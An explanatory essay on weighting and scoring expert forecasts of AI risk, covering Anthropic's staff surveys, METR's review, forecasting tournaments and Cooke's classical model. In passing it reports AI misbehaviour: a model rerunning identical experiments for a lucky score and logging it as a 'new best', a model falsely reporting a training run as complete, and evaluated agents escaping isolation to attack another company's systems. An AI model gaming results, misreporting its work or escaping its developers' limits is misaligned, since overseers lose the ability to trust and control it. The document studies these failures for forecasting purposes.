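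Anna's forecast would hardly change if she adopted Ben's view of AI progress, but it would move most of the way to his if she adopted his view of the consequences. They could therefore argue for years about how fast AI is improving without discussing the main reason their forecasts differ.

Karger and colleagues did a similar analysis for whole groups, using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts among its sources. They concluded that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that economic forecasters broadly agree about the consequences of such AI and differ over whether it will arrive.

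Much of this disagreement did not show in the overall forecasts. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert 3.0%. Assuming rapid progress, the medians were 3.5% and 5.3%. Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, so their views about it had little influence on their overall forecasts. Differences within each group were larger than those between groups, so the disagreement should not be attributed to economists and AI experts thinking differently.

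The method works only if everyone imagines the same scenario. Karger and colleagues described what AI systems could do but left open how quickly regulators and companies would let them do it. If Anna pictures strict regulation and Ben pictures none, their disagreement about politics will look like a disagreement about economics. More detailed scenarios would reduce this problem, but each would be less likely to match what happens.

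The adversarial collaboration allows a rough version of the same test for catastrophe. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AI that capable, dividing each side's final estimate of catastrophe by its chance of such AI gives the risk once such AI exists. That risk is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried participants. Almost the whole gap remains, so doubts about whether such AI will arrive this century can't explain it.

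The disagreement could still come partly from timing. If a sceptic expects AI to reach this level in 2095, their estimate covers only the five years of risk before the question closes. The two sides' median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world were 2045 and 2450, which suggests that they expect progress at very different speeds. An organiser could test this explanation by asking both sides to suppose that AI reaches this level in 2040 and to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in the following 50 years.

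## How do AI companies use their own researchers' judgement in safety decisions?

An AI company has to decide whether to release a new model long before experts agree on how dangerous such models are. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on asking its own staff what they think. It publishes their answers in system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each model.

Anthropic assesses whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, because models that good might speed up AI research so much that its ways of assessing risk stop working. The company used to rule this out with automated tests, but by November 2025 the tests were becoming too easy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks, and Anthropic would have been confident that the model couldn't do the job only if it had scored below 0.6. The score didn't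 show that the model could replace a researcher either, because the tasks were much shorter than real projects, so Anthropic also asked people who had used the model whether it could.

### What the staff said

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | 16 staff from a wider range of jobs | 18 staff |
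| Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | None said yes, but two said it nearly could | Two said it already could, and three said it probably could within three months | One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Estimated gain in productivity | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% | About fourfold, in a separate survey |
| Main basis for the decision | Automated tests, the survey and staff impressions | The survey | One official's judgement |

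For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had each surveyed staff member spend more than two hours testing the model on their own work and taking notes. Under its rule, the model would count as below the threshold if fewer than half of the staff said it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

A rule like this makes it harder to explain away unwelcome answers, but this one was lenient. It would still have been met if eight of the 18 had said that the model could replace a junior researcher. The result also depended on using the median. The median gain of 100% means doubled output, which is below the limit, but the mean gain of 220% means 3.2 times the output, which is above it.

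By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, and the decision depended mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked whether, with better software and tools around it, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven of the 16 respondents thought this unlikely. Anthropic then contacted the other five, partly because some of their answers were inconsistent. For instance, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or thought less of the model's abilities on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

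Checking for misunderstandings was sensible, but Anthropic checked only the answers that suggested danger. Some of the other 11 respondents may also have misread the question. In an IDEA panel, everyone takes part in the second round, so the result can move in either direction.

*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, found further problems with Anthropic's argument. One of the five respondents never directly said that the model fell short. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed a higher level of safeguards, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

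The most serious flaw was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. If one in six technical staff would have said yes, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 surveyed did, so a larger survey would give a better idea of what the staff thought. But even if 500 people answered "below 50%", their answers wouldn't show whether the risk was tiny.

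METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it released the model. A correct decision is therefore weak evidence that the survey was a good way to reach it.

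Anthropic left the first answers for Mythos Preview unchanged, though it suspected that discussing them with the respondents would have lowered them. Five of the 18 answers were worrying, about the same proportion as in February, when five of 16 were. This time, the decision depended mainly on the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who judged from talking to staff and watching their work that the model was not close to replacing them.

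The threshold had also changed. To reach it, a model now had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. So someone could believe that Mythos Preview could do an entry-level job and still agree that it was below the threshold.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Anthropic's staff can't easily find out whether their answers are right. In 2025, METR tested a similar kind of judgement in a trial where the results came quickly (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss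 then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI. On average, the developers' answers imply the following times with AI:

- Before starting, they expected it to take 76 minutes.
- After finishing the study, they believed it had taken 80 minutes.
- It had actually taken 119 minutes.

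Experts outside the trial were no more accurate. Economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, even though METR offered them up to $50 for an accurate forecast.

The developers went wrong in comparing the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI. Nobody saw the same task done both ways, so years of experience provide little feedback on that comparison. METR could make it only because randomly assigning the tasks produced two similar sets. The developers reported their own working times, so the trial doesn't show that people can't keep track of time.

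This slowdown finding is now dated. It applied to experienced developers using early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well, and its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% slower. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero.

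METR doesn't trust these estimates either. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably deterred some too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If the missing people and tasks are those that benefit most from AI, the trial understates AI's effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and it is changing the trial's design. Its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments and giving everyone fixed tasks.

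As AI tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to go without them and harder to check what users say about them.

The first trial gives a reason to doubt Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, but it doesn't show which way their safety judgements err. If they exaggerate the help, as the developers in the trial did, the model is less capable than they think, which is the safer mistake. The question about three months of improvements is different because it asks what the model could do with tools that don't exist yet. METR is especially doubtful that people can judge this for a model they have barely used, and they could easily underestimate what it could do.

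### Four times as productive as what?

Anthropic argues that the fourfold gain staff reported for Mythos Preview is far too small to double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to try out ideas. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the 4x figure means. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. But people may have done some of that work, such as producing a set of charts, only because AI made it easy. A much stronger claim is that AI helps as much as if everyone worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

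Under the stronger reading, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the effect on overall progress in two steps:

- With the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times, as fast.
- Research accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from using more computing power in training. Overall progress is therefore about ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75 times, as fast.

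On these assumptions, people would need to work about 5.3 times faster for progress to double, compared with roughly 40 times faster on Anthropic's. Redwood Research says its exponent is uncertain, and it doubts that Anthropic's staff work four times faster. Its rough guess is that they work 1.55 times faster, which would speed up progress by about 18% under the same formula.

A bigger survey wouldn't remove this ambiguity. The news site gentic.news reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent also estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without it. If they were all answering a vague question, their agreement is weak evidence of how fast research is going.

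In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff credited it with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each one and found that it was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledges that it mainly investigated claims of success, so it may have missed contributions that people had overlooked.

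It also interviewed researchers about why its models had recently improved faster than before, and concluded that people had made the key advances without much help from AI. The researchers' knowledge of the details is valuable, but they were also judging how much credit they deserved. Project records from the time would be a useful check on their accounts.

### When models do the rating

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models.

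Models can rate far more work than 16 busy employees can, and a single model with fixed instructions may be more consistent than a group of people, much as Goldberg's formulas were more consistent than the clinicians they imitated. But a model can also repeat the same error consistently. A Claude model might overrate work that resembles its own, or accept another model's false account of what it did. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview wrongly told a user that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress made so far.

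To test the ratings, Anthropic could give a random sample of the work to people who know the projects but haven't seen the model's ratings. They would have to check the records, since they could misremember who contributed what. Anthropic could also have the same model rate the work from February and August together, without dates, to check that the rise didn't come from a change in the rater.

The meaning of "leads" matters just as much. In the same month, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model was still well below its human researchers. Both claims can be true if Claude can lead many pieces of research without being able to do a researcher's whole job. But someone who sees only the 26% figure could easily think that Claude had replaced a quarter of the researchers.

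### Inside knowledge and its price

Outsiders can't simply take over these judgements, because Anthropic's staff can use a model on real research before anyone else has access to it, and they see failures that don't show up in a test score. In one case, Anthropic reports, Mythos Preview improved a program and then ran about 160 further experiments, most of which reran identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one such result in its notes as a "new best". Anyone who looked only at the final figure would have overestimated the model's research ability.

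A company's own researchers have a reason to say that a model has not crossed a threshold, because saying that it has may delay the company's product and reduce the value of any shares they own. They may also like to think that they have built something remarkable, which could make them overestimate how much the model increases their productivity. A high estimate of productivity alongside a reassuring answer about the threshold might therefore reflect either an accurate view of the model or both biases.

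Colleagues also influence one another and hear the same stories about a model, so their answers are not independent. An employee may be less willing to call a model dangerous when speaking directly with the people running the survey. Anthropic contacted five people about Opus 4.6, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured them, but METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

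An outside review reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR published the review in full and wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision to release that model but thinks Anthropic's system for making such decisions has broken down, and that every other company's system is worse.

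Anthropic used some of the remedies from structured elicitation, but not together. For the Opus 4.5 survey, it gave people time to study the model and had a rule for interpreting their answers. For Opus 4.6, it widened the sample and published the original answers and the revised result, but set no rule in advance. None of the three system cards describes an anonymous second round for everyone, a range around each person's estimate, or seed questions to show whose judgement deserved more weight.

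Redwood Research would like an outside organisation to run the surveys, ideally in the same way at every AI company. It would prefer answers from employees who have thought carefully about what "uplift" means over a representative sample. Anthropic sees a drawback in relying on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, though people who rarely use a model can't say much about it. An outside organiser could survey both groups and publish their answers separately. If the heavy users were much more worried, the organiser could have the infrequent users try the model on their own work for a week, then ask them again.

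## Do questions that resolve early show whose long-range judgement to trust?

An organiser who asks 20 researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is could give more weight to those who have judged other things well. To identify them, he can add seed questions, whose answers he already knows or soon will. The best-known way to turn the results into weights is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*.

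### How Cooke's model weights experts

For each seed question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall in each outer interval for about 5% of the questions and in each inner interval for about 45%.

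Suppose four experts answer the same ten questions. The table shows how many of the ten true values fell in each interval.

| Expert | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Bea | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Carl | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Dan | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

To calculate the score, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, where s is the share of true values that fell in an interval and p is the share expected there. For Ada, 10% of the true values fell in each outer interval and 40% in each inner one.

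- The sum is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444.
- Multiplying this by twice the number of questions gives 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89.
- The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89, which is 0.83.

For Dan, the sum is 0.751, the second figure is 15.0 and the score is 0.002. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, though the approximation is crude with only ten questions. Dan's 90% ranges missed the truth on six of the ten questions, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

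Bea's ranges never missed, perhaps because they were very wide. Cooke accounts for width by multiplying each calibration score by an informativeness score, which measures how much more concentrated an expert's answer is than one spread evenly over the plausible values. If the answer is a percentage, an expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% as her three values scores 0, because her answer is no more concentrated than an even spread, while one who gives 10%, 20% and 40% scores 0.88.

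Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, such as 0.05, get no weight. Among the rest, calibration usually affects weight more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few. If Ada and Carl were equally informative, Ada would get about eight times Carl's weight, although their results differ on only two of the ten true values.

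In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen pointed out a weakness in the early evidence for the model. Analysts had often used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) avoided this by setting the weights on 80% of the seed questions from 33 studies and testing them on the rest. The weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness.

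The weighted panels outperformed the equally weighted panels because they were about twice as informative, although they were less well calibrated. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panels' wider ranges, which are wrong less often.

Splitting the seed questions also tests only whether skill carries over from one seed question to another, but the organiser wants to know whether it carries over to the question he can't check. He can ask about past eruptions of similar volcanoes when the study is about a volcano, but when it is about AI he can ask only about things like past test scores, not about past losses of control.

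### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. One aim was to find out whether people who forecast well over a few years also hold particular views about the rest of the century. Of the 169 participants, about half were superforecasters and half were experts, mostly people who worked on these risks in universities, research labs or think tanks. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, they debated 59 questions, many of which had several parts. They did so in four stages:

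- Each person forecast alone.
- Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
- The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
- Each mixed group saw another group's arguments before giving its final forecasts.

The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. They also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast.

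Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives the definitions. A catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median estimates of the chance of each outcome by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
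| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

FRI found that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap is nearly as large for nuclear war, where the experts' estimate of extinction risk is about seven times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. So some of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is in general, which knowing more about AI wouldn't settle.

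The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about human extinction. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months on such an odd project are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

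### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither side changed its views much over four months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could embarrass them by checking a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This group also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

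The first of these findings has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain this way, though people commonly overestimate how much others agree with them on any subject.

Participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly. The organisers had assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled that replies to comments often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

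More time probably wouldn't have helped much. The two sides hardly changed their views in FRI's later eight-week collaboration either, though it was entirely about AI. The tournament's organizers also contacted a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates.

### What had resolved by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the early forecasts turned out. The tournament had 172 questions, counting each part of a multi-part question separately, and 38 of them had known answers. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

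| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Large language models improved faster than either group expected, which probably explains all four of these results. The results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and one piece would favour the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' picture by about 65 to 1.

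The experts lost this advantage on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts overestimated it more. By 2024, machines were capturing 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

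Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The near tie is partly due to the choice of subjects. The experts tended to expect more change than the superforecasters, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, so a different mix of questions could have put one group clearly ahead.

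Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill. But as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, which simple rules predict well. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

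Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This is weak evidence that skill and low estimates of risk are unconnected. Thirty-eight questions, many of them easy, can't separate skill from luck very well. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores. The observed correlation would be only about 0.15. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 0.2 in either direction, so the connection could easily go unnoticed. The result does show that nobody can yet use the tournament's scores to dismiss either side.

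### A panel that forecasts every month

FRI started another project in June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions. The first three surveys covered general AI progress, the use of AI in science, and AI's adoption and effects on society. The fourth, in late 2025, covered AI research and the companies that do it.

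One question in the fourth survey was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

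The panel was wrong by about five years, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so a difference of three problems meant that a result forecast for 2030 arrived in the winter of 2025–26.

The panel's forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was also too cautious. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in its three easier tiers by 2030. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier.

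These misses fit an older pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment between 2021 and 2023 in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores. AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and some results were higher than almost anything they had thought plausible.

An analyst could use this pattern to correct the next benchmark forecast upwards, but it is less useful for identifying who has good judgement. When progress keeps beating expectations, the forecasters who always predict the fastest progress score best. They may understand AI unusually well, or they may expect every technology to advance quickly, in which case they would have done badly at forecasting hydrogen and carbon capture.

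LEAP's forecasts about society will take longer to check, and some will be hard to interpret. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. The survey listed the current figure as 2%, but the economists who had estimated it later revised their work, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. An expert who chose 18% because she expected a ninefold increase would have said 37% from the new starting point. If the true figure in 2030 is 37%, her forecast will look bad even though she was right about the rate of growth.

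The panel also forecast whether its average member will, in 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid as the scenario that describes AI progress up to then. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, while leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. Because the panel's own judgement will settle the question, members who share a blind spot could forecast their answer correctly even if that answer is wrong about AI progress.

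### From one year to thirty

Even a very good score over one year may be weak evidence of how well someone can forecast 2100. Accuracy probably falls with longer forecasts, though perhaps not as fast as people think. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts dropped less between forecasts of one or two years and forecasts of three to five years than he had expected from other people's descriptions of the study. Most of the study's 25-year questions have come due since he wrote, so someone could now check whether the people who did best over two years also did best over 25.

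If everyone's accuracy fell at the same rate over longer horizons, the best short-range forecasters would also be the best long-range forecasters. The greater worry is that short-range and long-range forecasting need different skills. Expecting little change usually works over one year, but a good thirty-year forecaster may need to recognise the one argument that explains why things won't go as usual. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave similar answers where they had plenty of past data, such as on global warming, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

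It is hard to learn whose long-range judgement to trust by scoring more short-range questions of the same kind. Researchers compared the tournament participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run questions, and their forecasts differed surprisingly little. When two camps give the same forecast, they get the same score, whatever happens. The tournament's scores could therefore show who forecasts carefully, but not which camp is right about AI.

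People with good records also disagree with one another. A reader of FRI's announcement noticed that several forecasters who had stood out in a 2023 contest run by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The reader warned that the sample was tiny and that many of these forecasters belonged to the same community. The same warning applies to citing the superforecasters' 0.38% as the judgement of people who have proved they can predict the future.

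Benchmark questions test forecasts of how fast AI will improve, which is only one part of a judgement about catastrophe. The superforecasters did badly on AI progress, but correcting that error may not raise their estimate of extinction by much. When the organisers asked them after the tournament to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%.

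So even if the superforecasters were completely wrong to doubt that AI would advance that far, correcting the mistake would less than triple their estimate. It would still be only a third of the experts' 3%, which already allowed for the possibility that such AI never arrives. Most of the remaining gap must come from what the two groups think such AI would do, and mathematics tests give no direct evidence about that.

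FRI will be able to compare scores over a longer period when the next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. FRI also plans to use questions about 2050 to check whether the people who did well in 2024 and 2030 are still ahead. Until then, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges, nobody knows how well weights based on short-range records work for long-range questions.

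### What to ask instead

The same work proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. These would produce many more scores, but FrontierMath shows that the milestones must be chosen carefully. Forecasts about a test that AI systems have almost finished can't distinguish a forecaster who expects steady progress from one who expects much more. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 report that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find, and the tournament's results support this.

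The most useful early questions are those on which the two camps strongly disagree now. Suppose the worried researchers give some event a 30% chance and the sceptics give it 25%. If the event happens, it favours the worried side by only 1.2 to 1. If the sceptics had said 1%, it would favour the worried side by 30 to 1. The event should also be one of the steps towards harm, such as an AI system getting around a safeguard or a company failing to stop it. Several questions about events with different causes are better than ten that all depend on how good the next model is.

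Events in 2026 could have provided such a test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

People had long warned that AI agents might ignore the limits set for them, but nobody can score a warning that general. The AI questions that had resolved in the tournament by 2025 were about benchmarks and other signs of progress. The 2023 collaboration came closer to the warning by asking whether testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The break-in makes such a finding easier to imagine, but it doesn't resolve the question, because attacking another company's computers doesn't require all three abilities.

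In 2023, an organiser could have asked whether a developer would confirm by the end of 2026 that its agents had entered another organisation's computers without permission. The answers might have separated the two camps. The same question about 2027 would be much less useful, because both camps would now give "yes" a high probability.

A better question for 2027 would be whether an AI agent will keep running on outside computers for a week after its developer tries to stop it. If the worried researchers said 20% and the sceptics 1%, such an event would favour the worried side by 20 to 1. A year without one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.2 to 1. The organiser would therefore also need to ask about smaller failures of control, including some that both sides expect within the year.

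## How can judgements be scored when the outcome may never be known?

Suppose an AI company delays a model for three months because a researcher thinks releasing it now would be dangerous. Nobody will ever see what would have happened without the delay, so even well-chosen early questions can't show whether she was right. An organiser can still compare her judgement with her other judgements or with other people's. These comparisons can be scored without an outcome, but the scores measure consistency, honesty or agreement, none of which guarantees that a judgement is correct.

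### Probabilities that contradict each other

A researcher says there is a 70% chance that a monitoring method will work on next year's models. Later in a long questionnaire, she gives a 50% chance that it will fail. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, whatever happens to the method.

She would score better if she lowered each of her two forecasts by ten points. The table shows the sum of their Brier scores, where lower is better.

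| | 70% and 50% | 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The method fails | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, another set will get a better Brier score whatever happens. An organiser can therefore find some mistakes before anyone knows the outcome.

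Several of these rules apply to forecasts of AI risk. Extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe defined to include it, and a catastrophe can't be more likely by 2050 than by 2100. Conditional forecasts also have to fit the overall one. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything by 2040, a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 1% = 15.7%. If she says 5%, she has to change at least one of her estimates, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. She may have overestimated the danger of such AI, or not thought about it when she gave the 5%.

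A forecaster can easily pass these tests without knowing anything about AI. Someone who gives a catastrophe 0.1% and its absence 99.9% passes, and so does someone who gives them 99% and 1%. A forecaster who sees related questions next to each other can also use arithmetic to make the answers consistent, so the organiser should spread the questions out. But if they are weeks apart, the answers may be inconsistent because the forecaster has changed her mind for a good reason.

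### Rating the same proposal twice

Shanteau, who had reviewed which professions judge well, proposed another test with David Weiss in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that experts must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides discrimination (how much an expert's judgements vary across different cases) by inconsistency (how much they vary across similar ones).

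In an invented example, three researchers estimate the chance that each of four proposed safety methods will still work on much more capable models. Months later, the organiser gives them the same four proposals, retitled and reordered.

| Proposal | Ines | Jonas | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, then 76% | 80%, then 50% | 20%, then 24% |
| B | 60%, then 64% | 50%, then 70% | 40%, then 36% |
| C | 40%, then 36% | 60%, then 30% | 60%, then 64% |
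| D | 20%, then 24% | 30%, then 50% | 80%, then 76% |
| Index | 155 | 0.9 | 155 |

Ines's index takes three steps to calculate:

- Her average estimates for the four proposals are 78, 62, 38 and 22, and her overall average is 50. Her discrimination is 2 × (28² + 12² + 12² + 28²)/3 = 1,237. The 2 is the number of estimates per proposal, and the 3 is one less than the number of proposals.
- Her two estimates for each proposal differ by 4 points. Her inconsistency is half the average squared difference, or 4²/2 = 8.
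- Dividing 1,237 by 8 gives 155.

Jonas's discrimination is 283 and his inconsistency is 325, so his index is 0.9, about what someone would typically get by answering at random. Kim gets the same index as Ines although their estimates are opposites. If A and B turn out to work and C and D don't, Kim will have been consistently wrong. Kim may have been rating how well the proposals were written. A computer program that rated proposals by their length would give each proposal the same rating every time, so its inconsistency would be zero and its index infinite.

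A low index is therefore more informative than a high one. If Jonas gives the same proposal 80% and later 50% without learning anything new, at least one of his answers is a poor estimate. Ines's high index shows only that she is responding to something in the proposals, and the organiser still has to find out whether it matters.

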